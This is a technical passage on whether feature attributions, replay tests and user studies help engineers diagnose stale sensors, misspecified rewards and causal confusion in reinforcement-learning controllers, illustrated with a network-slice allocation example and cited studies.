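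Completeness and linearity are two of the four properties of the Shapley formula. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value. If attributions are linear, those for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves, such as whether its output rises or falls when a feature changes slightly.

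The slice example shows how this can happen. With (10, 10) as the only reference, the Shapley values for queues of 25 and 20 depend on just four outputs:

| Input (q_A, q_B) | Ordinary policy | Another policy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 50 | 50 |
| (25, 10) | 80 | 80 |
| (10, 20) | 40 | 40 |
| (25, 20) | 70 | 70 |
| (24, 20) | 68 | 72 |
| (5, 20) | 30 | 70 |

The first four rows are identical, so both policies have attributions of +30 and −10. But when A's queue falls from 25 to 24, the ordinary policy lowers its request and the other policy raises it. With the corrected queue of 5 from History 1, one requests 30 blocks and the other 70. You therefore can't predict the result of a replay test from the attributions.

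A larger background set involves more inputs, but the attributions depend only on averages of the model's outputs over them. A flexible model's response near the logged input can change while those averages stay the same.

The theorems show only that attributions can fail in this way. For example, the ordinary policy is linear before the limits apply, so dividing the attribution of +30 by the 15 units by which A's queue exceeds the reference gives the correct slope of 2 blocks per unit. With a neural network, an engineer has to try other inputs to know whether such a calculation is safe.

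Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model repeatedly on the inputs relevant to that question. A replay test does this for the question "what would the policy have done with the correct reading?" An attribution can give the same answer if its only reference is the corrected input, (5, 20). It then assigns 0 to B's queue and 70 − 30 = +40 to A's queue. But choosing that reference requires knowing the real queue.

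A feature can affect the output even when its attribution is zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which a single feature is relevant to the prediction and its SHAP score is zero. This can happen when a feature's effects in different situations cancel. If a long queue in A raised the request by 10 blocks when B was quiet and lowered it by 10 when B was busy, its Shapley value would be ½(10 − 10) = 0.

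### Causal confusion

A policy can also rely on a correlation that held in training but fails later. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) call this causal confusion in *ReCCoVER*. They illustrate it with a medical system that has learned to associate arm pain with heart attacks and recommends emergency care for a minor arm injury.

Suppose that in training, the queues of A and B were always equal. A policy that requests

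20 + 2q_B

blocks for A is then optimal. It gives A exactly what it needs, within the limits, even though it never looks at A's queue. In operation, A's queue is 5 and B's is 20. The policy requests 60 blocks for A, which needs 30, and leaves B 10 blocks short. This looks like hoarding, but the readings are correct, the reward is sound, and the network has enough blocks for both.

Relative to the quiet state, B's queue has an attribution of +20 and A's has zero, which would surprise anyone who expected A's share to depend on A's demand. The attributions cannot show whether relying on B's queue is a mistake, because the policy would work well if the two queues still always moved together.

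Gajcin and Dusparic test this by breaking the correlation on purpose:

1. They select critical states, those whose value is at least as high as that of every state the agent can reach next.
2. In each one, they force a single feature to another value. They keep only the altered states that the agent has rarely or never visited.
3. They let the policy act from the altered state for a few steps and record its return.
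4. They compare this return with those of policies trained on different subsets of the features. A single neural network learns all these policies, with a random subset of features hidden in each training episode.

If the original policy fails and a policy trained without one of the features does well, the diagnosis is causal confusion. If every policy fails, the altered situation may be too difficult. In the slice example, setting A's queue to 5 while B's stays at 20 would reveal the problem, because a policy trained without B's queue would request only 30 blocks for A.

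Gajcin and Dusparic first tested their method on a taxi task with an added passenger descriptor that strongly influenced the choice of destination. They scrambled the destination during training, so the agent had to rely on the descriptor. The method flagged four of the 16 critical states it examined, one for each possible destination, and in all four the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. It flagged no states just before a pickup, because the destination doesn't matter at that point. After they trained a policy that used the destination and ignored the descriptor once the passenger was on board, the method flagged no states.

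In the second task, an agent driving a car had learned to copy the vehicle in front and ignore the traffic light. The method flagged one of two critical states, the one in which the vehicle ahead drove through a red light and the agent followed. As a repair, Gajcin and Dusparic hid the other vehicle's action only when the agent stood at a red light, because hiding the vehicle throughout would have removed information the agent needs to avoid a collision.

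The repaired car also trained in an environment where the vehicle ahead sometimes ran the light. This experience alone might have taught it to watch the light, so the result does not show that hiding the feature was necessary. The researchers also planted both faults themselves and identified the affected states by hand. They trained policies on only four feature subsets for the taxi and three for the car. A network controller with dozens of inputs has far too many subsets to try, so an engineer would first have to choose a few suspicious features. Attributions are a reasonable way to choose them.

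### Hoarding caused by delay

The causes can also look alike. Suppose A's reading is so late that, given the controller's inputs, A's real queue is equally likely to be 5 or 25. B's queue is 20, so B needs 50 blocks. A needs either 30 or 70.

The expected reward for giving A x blocks, where x is between 30 and 70, is

−0.4 × ½ × (70 − x) − 0.3 × max(0, x − 50).

Up to 50 blocks, each additional block for A raises A's expected reward by 0.2 without lowering B's. Beyond 50, each one still raises A's by 0.2 but lowers B's by 0.3. The best allocation is therefore 50 blocks for A, with an expected reward of −4. Half the time, A's queue is 5, and 20 of its blocks lie idle. The controller keeps these spare blocks because it cannot see A's queue, which might be longer. An operator might mistake them for the effect of a headroom bonus.

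With other odds, the extra blocks A gets as insurance can leave B short. If A's queue is 25 with probability 0.8, each block beyond 50 avoids an expected penalty of 0.32 but adds one of 0.3, so the best allocation to A is 70. In the other 20% of cases, A's queue is 5, so A has 40 spare blocks while B lacks 20, as in History 2. Here the reward contains no bonus, and the policy is optimal given the information available to it.

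Changing the reward would make the symptom disappear, but that would not show that the reward was at fault. A fresh reading of the queue would be a better repair, because the controller could then give A 70 blocks when the queue is 25 and 30 when it is 5, raising the expected reward from −6 to −4.8. The policy may need retraining with the same reward to use the new reading.

### The order of tests

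The tests in the following table provide information that attributions lack. They start with the one that takes the least effort, and each makes the later ones easier to interpret.

| Test | Stale observation | Misspecified reward | Conflict between objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freshness check: compare the reading with its time stamp and an independent measurement | old or wrong reading | correct reading | correct reading |
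| 2. Replay test: run the same policy on the corrected reading | different action, smaller shortage | nothing to correct | nothing to correct |
| 3. Base value, using healthy background records | normal | may be higher than typical needs justify | normal |
| 4. Component values, using the real state | no good reason for the chosen action | an unwanted or wrongly weighted term favours it | legitimate terms favour different actions |
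| 5. Feasibility, using the real state | all targets attainable | all targets attainable | no action meets every target |
| 6. Retraining with a changed reward | may hide the symptom | unwanted behaviour disappears | shortage moves elsewhere |

The results for the three histories are below. The component values compare giving A 70 blocks with giving it 50. The retraining test removes the headroom bonus in History 2 and raises B's penalty from 0.3 to 0.5 in the other two.

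| Test | History 1 | History 2 | History 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's queue: received / real | 25 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 25 / 25 |
| Request for A with the real queue | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Base value | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Component differences | latency 0, throughput −6 | headroom +8, throughput −6 | latency +8, throughput −6 |
| Blocks needed, of 100 | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| A's blocks after retraining | 50 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
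| Shortage after retraining | none | none | A lacks 20 |

The last two rows show why retraining should not come first. In History 1, raising B's penalty ends the shortage because the new policy splits the blocks evenly when it receives queues of 25 and 20. The sensor is still stale, though, and the improvement could mislead an engineer into blaming the old reward. When A's queue actually reaches 25, the new policy will leave A 20 blocks short. The freshness check and replay test would have revealed the stale sensor without changing the policy.

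A positive result doesn't end the investigation either. If A's sensor were stale in History 2, the freshness check would find it, but the replay test would still return 70 blocks. Repairing the sensor would be sensible, but it would leave B short.

The tests also don't show what the operator wants. If the operator values B's missing blocks at 0.5, History 3 gives the same results in both tables. Retraining shows that the weights determine which slice goes short, but not which slice should. The simplest way to find out is to ask the operator whether a shortage of 20 blocks would be worse in A or in B.

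Causal confusion has a different pattern. For the policy that requests 20 + 2q_B, the readings are correct, the base value is a normal 40, and the network can serve both slices. But with queues of 5 and 20, its 60 blocks for A score 3 points less than an even split under its own reward. When a decision scores badly under the reward that trained it, the fault is more likely in the training or the available information than in the reward. It is safer to calculate the score from the reward formula where possible, because a value network trained on the same traffic may have learned the same false correlation.

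Retraining is a noisy test, so it should change one part of the reward at a time and use several random seeds, with a control group retrained on the old reward. Behaviour is a better measure than feature rankings, because a new seed alone can reverse the order of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports this effect for supervised learning.

### Editing the training log instead of retraining

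If engineers have kept a complete log of the training, they can sometimes test a change to the reward without collecting new experience. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this for a simulated car. The car's policy is a table with a value for each action in each state, and the log records every update to that table. The researchers labelled an update a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. They then repeated the updates in their original order in three ways:

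- FULL keeps every update and reproduces the trained table exactly.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps the bad experiences but removes their penalties.

On the full driving task, FULL reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while SKIP and NEUTRALIZE never reached it. On a loop without obstacles, FULL succeeded from all 40, SKIP from 27 and NEUTRALIZE from 9. Removing the penalty can be worse than removing the whole experience, because the table still learns from the progress the car made just before it went wrong. But in three of the six training stages, the three versions differed by at most two starting positions.

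The method can also trace a single decision. In one state, the car brakes and steers left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, accelerating had taken it off the road. The following figures show by how much the table prefers braking to accelerating:

| Treatment of the experience from episode 435 | Preference for braking left |
|---|---|
| kept, with its penalty | +6.14 |
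| kept, without its penalty | +0.48 |
| left out | −1.49 |

The experience shifts the preference by 7.63. About 5.66 of this comes from the penalty and 1.97 from the rest of the experience, including the episode ending there. A feature attribution could not separate these two effects, because the finished table already combines them.

Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions shortly before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed. In 46 cases, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences (median size one) made the trained agent choose the failing policy's action. Removing the same number of bad experiences chosen at random from elsewhere never changed the decision. But removing ordinary experiences of the alternative action also changed the decision in 6 of the 26 cases where the same state offered any.

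They also handed control back to the trained agent at nine of these moments. It reached the goal in three cases. In the other six, the car was already within four steps of leaving the road, too late to recover. Once they had removed the relevant bad experiences, the agent reached the goal in none of the cases.

The large effect on the full task may partly reflect how much of the log the researchers changed. Bad experiences made up about 22 per cent of the updates there, and the researchers did not try removing an equal number of ordinary ones. Many decisions were also close to ties, which a small edit can reverse. The researchers trained each stage only once.

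For the slice controller, an engineer could run a similar test by subtracting the headroom bonus from every logged reward and repeating the updates. If the edited table no longer gave A 70 blocks, the bonus would be responsible for the hoarding learned from that log. This takes less computation than retraining, but it uses only the allocations the old policy tried. A retrained controller would explore differently and might learn about allocations that hardly appear in the log. The exact calculation also works only for a table. With a neural network, the engineer would have to estimate the effect of each experience and then check the estimates.

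### Writing down predictions first

Engineers who have already seen an attribution can easily find a story that fits it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) propose that engineers first write down what they expect, based on the reward and their knowledge of the plant, and only then compare it with the attributions. A match supports the interpretation, while a mismatch means that either the controller has a fault or the engineers have overlooked something about the situation.

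They developed this workflow for a controller at a large German manufacturer of household appliances. The controller decides which of eight product types a pre-assembly station should make next, in lots of 50. The products wait in a buffer until one of four final assembly stations needs them. The controller's main aim is to keep the final stations from standing idle, which conflicts with its secondary aim of avoiding the work of switching between products.

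The reward penalises criticality, which is the demand for a product over the next 24 hours divided by how long the buffered stock of that product will last. It also penalises switching products and letting any product's stock fall below 30 minutes' supply, but it has no direct penalty for idle time. The low-stock penalty encourages a reserve, like the headroom bonus in History 2, but it doesn't reward stock above the threshold.

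Fischer and colleagues derived two main hypotheses:

- High demand for a product and low stock should make the controller more likely to produce it.
- Having just made a product should make the controller more likely to make it again, because this avoids a switch. The effect may reverse if another product has become critical.

The exception in the second hypothesis could explain almost any result, since a positive attribution would confirm that the controller avoids switching and a negative one could always be explained by criticality. The exception therefore applies only when a reversal coincides with high criticality for the product made next. In one example, the controller stopped making product 5, whose criticality was zero, and switched to product 8, whose criticality was 1.098.

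The test is not fully independent, because Fischer and colleagues had already studied which products the controller made, and in what order, before they wrote the hypotheses, and they planned to compute the attributions on the same 103 decisions. The test would be stricter if they wrote the predictions before the controller ran on a new week of orders.

Deriving the hypotheses from the reward is also risky, because a faulty reward then produces predictions that match the faulty behaviour. In History 2, an engineer who reads the headroom bonus would predict 70 blocks for A at every queue length, and the zero attributions would confirm it. Someone who knows only what the slices are for would predict that A's share rises with A's queue, and the attributions would contradict this. It is therefore better to write two lists of predictions, one from the reward formula and one from knowledge of the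 service, and to examine the reward wherever they disagree.

In History 1, both lists would include the prediction that a long queue in A brings A more blocks. The attribution of +30 matches this prediction even though A's queue has already drained to 5, so the workflow still needs the freshness check and the replay test.

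## Evidence on whether attributions help people find and repair faults

A correct attribution can still do little to help someone form a theory about a fault and choose a repair. Researchers can measure how well people do this with and without attributions. Most of the evidence below comes from students and volunteers who judged game-playing agents or image classifiers, so it applies only indirectly to an engineer with a faulty network controller.

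### Early studies with game-playing agents

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether people could recognise an agent with a planted flaw. They trained agents to imitate an expert at Breakout and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values in those pixels and had to rely on the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play.

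They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind, first plain and then with saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn over an image. The students said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Answer | Plain video | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Agent with hints | 15 | 8 |
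| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The maps probably helped, but some of the improvement may have come from a second look, because every student saw the plain videos first and no group watched plain videos twice. The hint pixels were also easy to spot, since a bright spot outside the playing area is suspicious to anyone. The flaw resembles causal confusion more than any of the three causes, because the agent saw correct pixels and learned by imitation, without a reward.

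The same paper describes a possible case of reward misspecification. In MsPacman, attribution maps showed several partly trained agents attending to the maze's corridors and ignoring the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward, and they noticed that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. They did not report retraining the agent with a penalty, so the missing penalty is only a plausible explanation for why the agents ignored the ghosts. Anyone reading the reward would also have found the omission without the maps.

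Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward bars, which display the component values of each action. They recruited 124 students without training in AI to watch the agent in the strategy game described earlier. One group saw the maps, another the bars, a third both, and a control group neither. The students predicted the agent's next attack 14 times during the game and described at the end how it made decisions.

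Students who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, the evidence for an effect was stronger for the reward bars (p = 0.012) than for the maps (p = 0.086). The agent's values exaggerated the penalties for damaging friendly units. Only eight students noticed this error, and all eight had seen reward bars. This supports using component values to look for faults in the reward or in value estimates, but most students who saw the bars overlooked the error.

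Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions. At three of them, the students with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Students with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. An engineer who adds a component table to every waterfall chart may therefore understand the controller better but take longer to predict what it will do.

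In CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, attributions helped researchers explain individual failures of a trained agent, which failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted into the buzzsaw in mid-air. The fault was in the agent's observation, which was incomplete rather than stale.

The researchers also tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of 10,000 levels, while other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that they had found a feature the agent used. The unedited agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so it must have used other features to detect them too. But the researchers selected the failures they presented, and they did not check whether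 someone could have explained those failures from the video alone.

### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

Such tests were unusual. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, rather than only describing what it attended to. Only three of the 46 (7 per cent) came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

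Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting each claim into what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and which behaviour follows. They applied this to a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which players can dig a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them. Maps often highlight the tunnel, so observers conclude that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them.

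If the agent responds to tunnels in general, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. The researchers mirrored the brick pattern, and in another version mirrored the ball and paddle too. The highlighting did not follow the tunnel in either version. The agent therefore doesn't respond to tunnels in general, but it may still aim at the one it usually digs. The experiment measured how the highlighting changed, not where the agent sent the ball.

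The researchers changed the game's state and then rendered a new image from it, whereas most saliency methods alter pixels and can produce images the game would never render. An engineer can likewise either replace A's queue in a logged input, which is quick, or change the traffic in a simulator, which keeps all the readings consistent with one another.

For the slice controller, a claim in this form would be that A's queue has a large attribution, so the policy tracks A's demand and A's share will fall when its queue shortens. This prediction is correct for the ordinary policy but wrong for the alternative policy used to illustrate the impossibility theorems, even though the attribution is +30 in both cases.

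### Planted faults in image classifiers

Supervised learning allows more tightly controlled experiments because researchers can plant a known fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of fault. They compared attribution maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise.

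In one test, the training images showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier then distinguished skies from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned the background. The attribution maps reflected this, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map of the background's influence. Against a simpler reference that marked the whole background equally, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

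In one experiment, researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. For a mislabelled image, the attribution map looked much like the one from a classifier trained with the correct label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. The maps therefore did little to show which labels were wrong.

**Damaged weights.** When the researchers reset a network's upper layers to random values, several methods that modify the usual gradient calculation, such as guided backpropagation, produced almost the same maps as before. Because these maps hardly depend on the upper layers, they cannot reveal damage there.

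Attribution maps for pictures of clothing sometimes looked similar whether the network had been trained on clothing or on other kinds of image. For most methods, though, a simple calculation showed that the two networks' pixel rankings were almost unrelated, which visual inspection would have missed.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. The median ratings under the three attribution methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the misleading background, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model with wrong labels. Participants rated the model with wrong labels lowest overall, although the maps hardly reveal that fault. They said they had relied mostly on the predictions,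 which were visibly wrong.

The researchers in these tests knew what to look for, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when nobody suspects that a model relies on a shortcut. In one task, a classifier estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class, so that the classifier learned to rely on it.

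Attributions could reveal the tag when the researchers examined images that contained it. They worked much less well for the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. They also gave false positives. When the researchers added the tag to images given to a classifier that did not rely on it, the attribution maps still resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarities from 0.41 to 0.81.

They compared maps of ordinary, untagged images from sound and faulty classifiers, to imitate a user who does not suspect the tag, and concluded that the maps would not alert such a user. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity between the maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. The maps did change, but a user who has only the faulty classifier cannot see the change, and cannot tell from an untagged image that a tag is the reason for it.

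In the accompanying study, 200 people rated models in the same way as before. The researchers warned half the groups about possible shortcuts, and some participants saw only predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

| Model and participants | Attributions (SmoothGrad) | Test of named concepts | Influential training images | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, not warned | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
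| Faulty, not warned | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sound, warned | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty, warned | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been warned, because none led them to clearly reject the faulty model. That seems right for deployment decisions. For debugging, the one-point drop with attributions may still be of some use, since doubt is often enough to start an investigation.

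### What carries over to controllers

The misleading background corresponds to causal confusion, and the results on it are fairly encouraging for a controller with a few named measurements. Suppose half the records have both queues at 10 and half have both at 20, and the policy requests 20 + 2q_B blocks for A. At (20, 20), the marginal method gives B's queue +10 and A's queue 0. An engineer who knows what the slices are for would find this odd, even without suspecting the fault beforehand. The conditional method gives each queue +5, as it would for a sound policy that requests 20 + 2q_A, so it doesn't reveal the shortcut on ordinary traffic.

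Wrong labels are the closest counterpart to a misspecified reward, because both train the model toward the wrong target. But a model still learns most of what it should when a tenth of its labels are randomly wrong, whereas a headroom bonus affects every decision. The results for wrong labels are therefore weak evidence about a reward that is consistently wrong.

A stale observation, like the unfamiliar images, is a fault in the input at the time of use. It is harder to spot, because a queue of 25 looks normal whether or not it is current, while a person can see that a shoe is not a dog. Nothing in these experiments corresponds to a real conflict between objectives, because every image had a correct answer.

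The user studies may overstate how well people would do with a controller. Participants recognised bad classifiers mainly by their wrong answers, but in the slice network the visible symptom is the same in all three histories, so it can't show which one occurred. The studies could also understate how well people would do, because network engineers know their equipment much better than volunteers know dog breeds.

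### Measuring whether an explanation helped

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking users how satisfied or confident they feel. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings measure users' opinions but not whether the explanation helped them do anything. They propose five objective measures for debugging, illustrated here with questions about the slice controller.

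| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Next action | How many blocks will A get with queues of 15 and 15? |
| Goal | Which of these rewards produced this policy? |
| Sub-goal | What is the controller trying to achieve over the next few minutes? |
| Counterfactual policy | Which change in the readings would lower A's share from 70 blocks to 30? |
| Time taken | How long did the person need to answer? |

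Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal and that response times are very noisy. The question about the goal is the most useful for diagnosing a misspecified reward, but it requires training a separate policy for each candidate reward.

A person could answer all these questions correctly and still be unable to tell History 1 from History 3, because both have the same policy and reward. To study diagnosis, researchers would also have to ask participants whether the reading was current and whether the network had enough blocks for both slices.

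*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) summarises some recent user studies that compared kinds of explanation. Towers and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds on Pac-Man. A 2024 study of a driving agent found that reward decomposition worked best when combined with examples of what would have happened after a different action. In 2021, Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they viewed altered game states. This result is directly relevant to faulty observations, although the explanations were not attributions.

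*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) lets users search recordings of an agent's behaviour, for example for clips in which a car starts in lane 2 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The researchers built faulty driving agents that behaved normally until a particular situation triggered a switch to a different policy, which in one agent tried to hit other cars. Thirteen people with some training in AI looked for the trigger, eight with the search tool and five with clips selected by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS.

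All eight users of the search tool identified the trigger when choosing from four options. When they had to propose one themselves, six revised their first idea after searching, and four of those got closer to the answer. Only one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users revised her idea, and it became less accurate. The sample is tiny, and the planted fault doesn't exactly match any of the three causes, although a policy that seeks collisions resembles one trained on a misspecified reward. The study didn't compare the tool with attributions, but it suggests that a convenient way to search the log can help an investigator a lot.

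### EvalXRL: measuring the repair

EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, would measure whether an explanation leads to a successful repair. A coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and run programs, receives a deliberately broken controller and one explanation method. It may use the method repeatedly, change the code and retrain the controller. The benchmark then scores the result:

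score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

where P is performance after the repair, before the repair and without the fault. The main score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, but the researchers also plan to report it without these limits, because a repair can make a controller worse.

The design includes two controls to compare the scores against. In one, the coding agent gets no explanation method and works from the code, the controller's weights and the environment. In the other, called the oracle, it gets a plain description of the fault. The published paper contains only the design and its hypotheses, and a pilot run was to follow.

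The planned faults cover two of the three causes:

| Planned fault | Closest cause |
|---|---|
| A data-centre temperature sensor reads 5°C too high | faulty observation |
| The cooling controller saves energy momentarily by oscillating, and breaches temperature limits over several steps | misspecified reward |
| Traffic lights switch back and forth, which raises throughput per second but lengthens queues | misspecified reward |
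| In a grid world, the reward for a large treasure falls from 10 to 1.5, so staying near small ones pays | misspecified reward |
| A cooling controller trained in summer runs in winter | neither; operation differs from training |

Another fault lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A large treasure with a reward of 10 is then worth only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 from two steps away, less than a small treasure worth 1 that the agent can take now. The controller's reward would seem to undervalue large treasures, although it is correct.

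The design includes no delayed or frozen reading and no real conflict between objectives. A conflict would not fit the formula. In History 3 there is nothing to repair, so the clean and broken controllers perform equally and the denominator is zero.

A wrong diagnosis can also earn a high repair score. Suppose A's sensor is stuck at 25, A's real queue is 5 half the time and 25 the other half, and B's queue is always 20. The ordinary policy then scores −6 on average, compared with −3 if the sensor worked. A coding agent that mistakenly blames the reward might raise B's penalty and retrain, which leads to an even split and an average of −4 under the original reward. Its repair score would be 2/3, even though the sensor is still stuck. Rachum and colleagues avoid grading the stated cause because they expect such judgments to be subjective. But when a fault is planted and its cause is known,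 a multiple-choice question about the cause could supplement the score.

They also predict that at least one explanation method will do worse than no method for some fault, because its output will be true but unrelated to the cause. The frozen sensor in the slice example is such a case, because a coding agent that trusted the attribution ranking would start with B's healthy sensor.

Results for coding agents may not hold for people, who read charts differently. The researchers suggest checking this with about 12 software engineers. A coding agent may also recognise common faults from its training data, so including the control without an explanation method would help show how much the explanations contribute.

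### Attributions compared with code and logs

That control matters because reading the code may be enough to find many faults. EvalXRL puts the 5°C error in the function that produces the observation, where a coding agent might find the added constant. In a real plant, the error would be in the sensor and the code would look correct. The benchmark could therefore underestimate how much attributions help with faulty sensors.

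There is an even stronger reason to read the code first when the reward may be misspecified. The reward formula shows both the missing penalty in MsPacman and the headroom bonus in History 2. Attributions become more useful when the reward is long or learned, or when it looks reasonable but the controller still behaves strangely. Adding up what the slices need shows directly whether a conflict is real.

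Related work on language models also gives reason for caution. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark in which no explanation method helped an automated predictor more than giving it no explanation. In a 2026 benchmark for auditing models, most methods that used a model's internals did no better than questioning the model with the same budget. Raw logs do not always help either. In another study Rachum and colleagues cite, adding full execution traces helped language models repair programs in only two of six configurations.

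The best evidence that attributions help find faults comes from the walking robot described earlier, where using the policy's gradients together with unusual readings identified far more faulty sensors than using unusual readings alone. No person took part in that comparison, so it does not show how much time an engineer would save.

How much time attributions can save depends on how long it takes to check a sensor. Suppose a controller has 100 sensors, one of them is faulty, and each manual check takes 10 minutes. Checking them in random order takes 505 minutes on average. If an attribution method has an even chance of placing the faulty sensor among its top five, checking those five first lowers the average to about 280 minutes. But if every reading has a time stamp, a script can find a delayed one in seconds, and the ranking saves no time. Attributions are therefore likely to save the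 most time on faults such as bias, which a script cannot easily detect and someone may have to check for on site.
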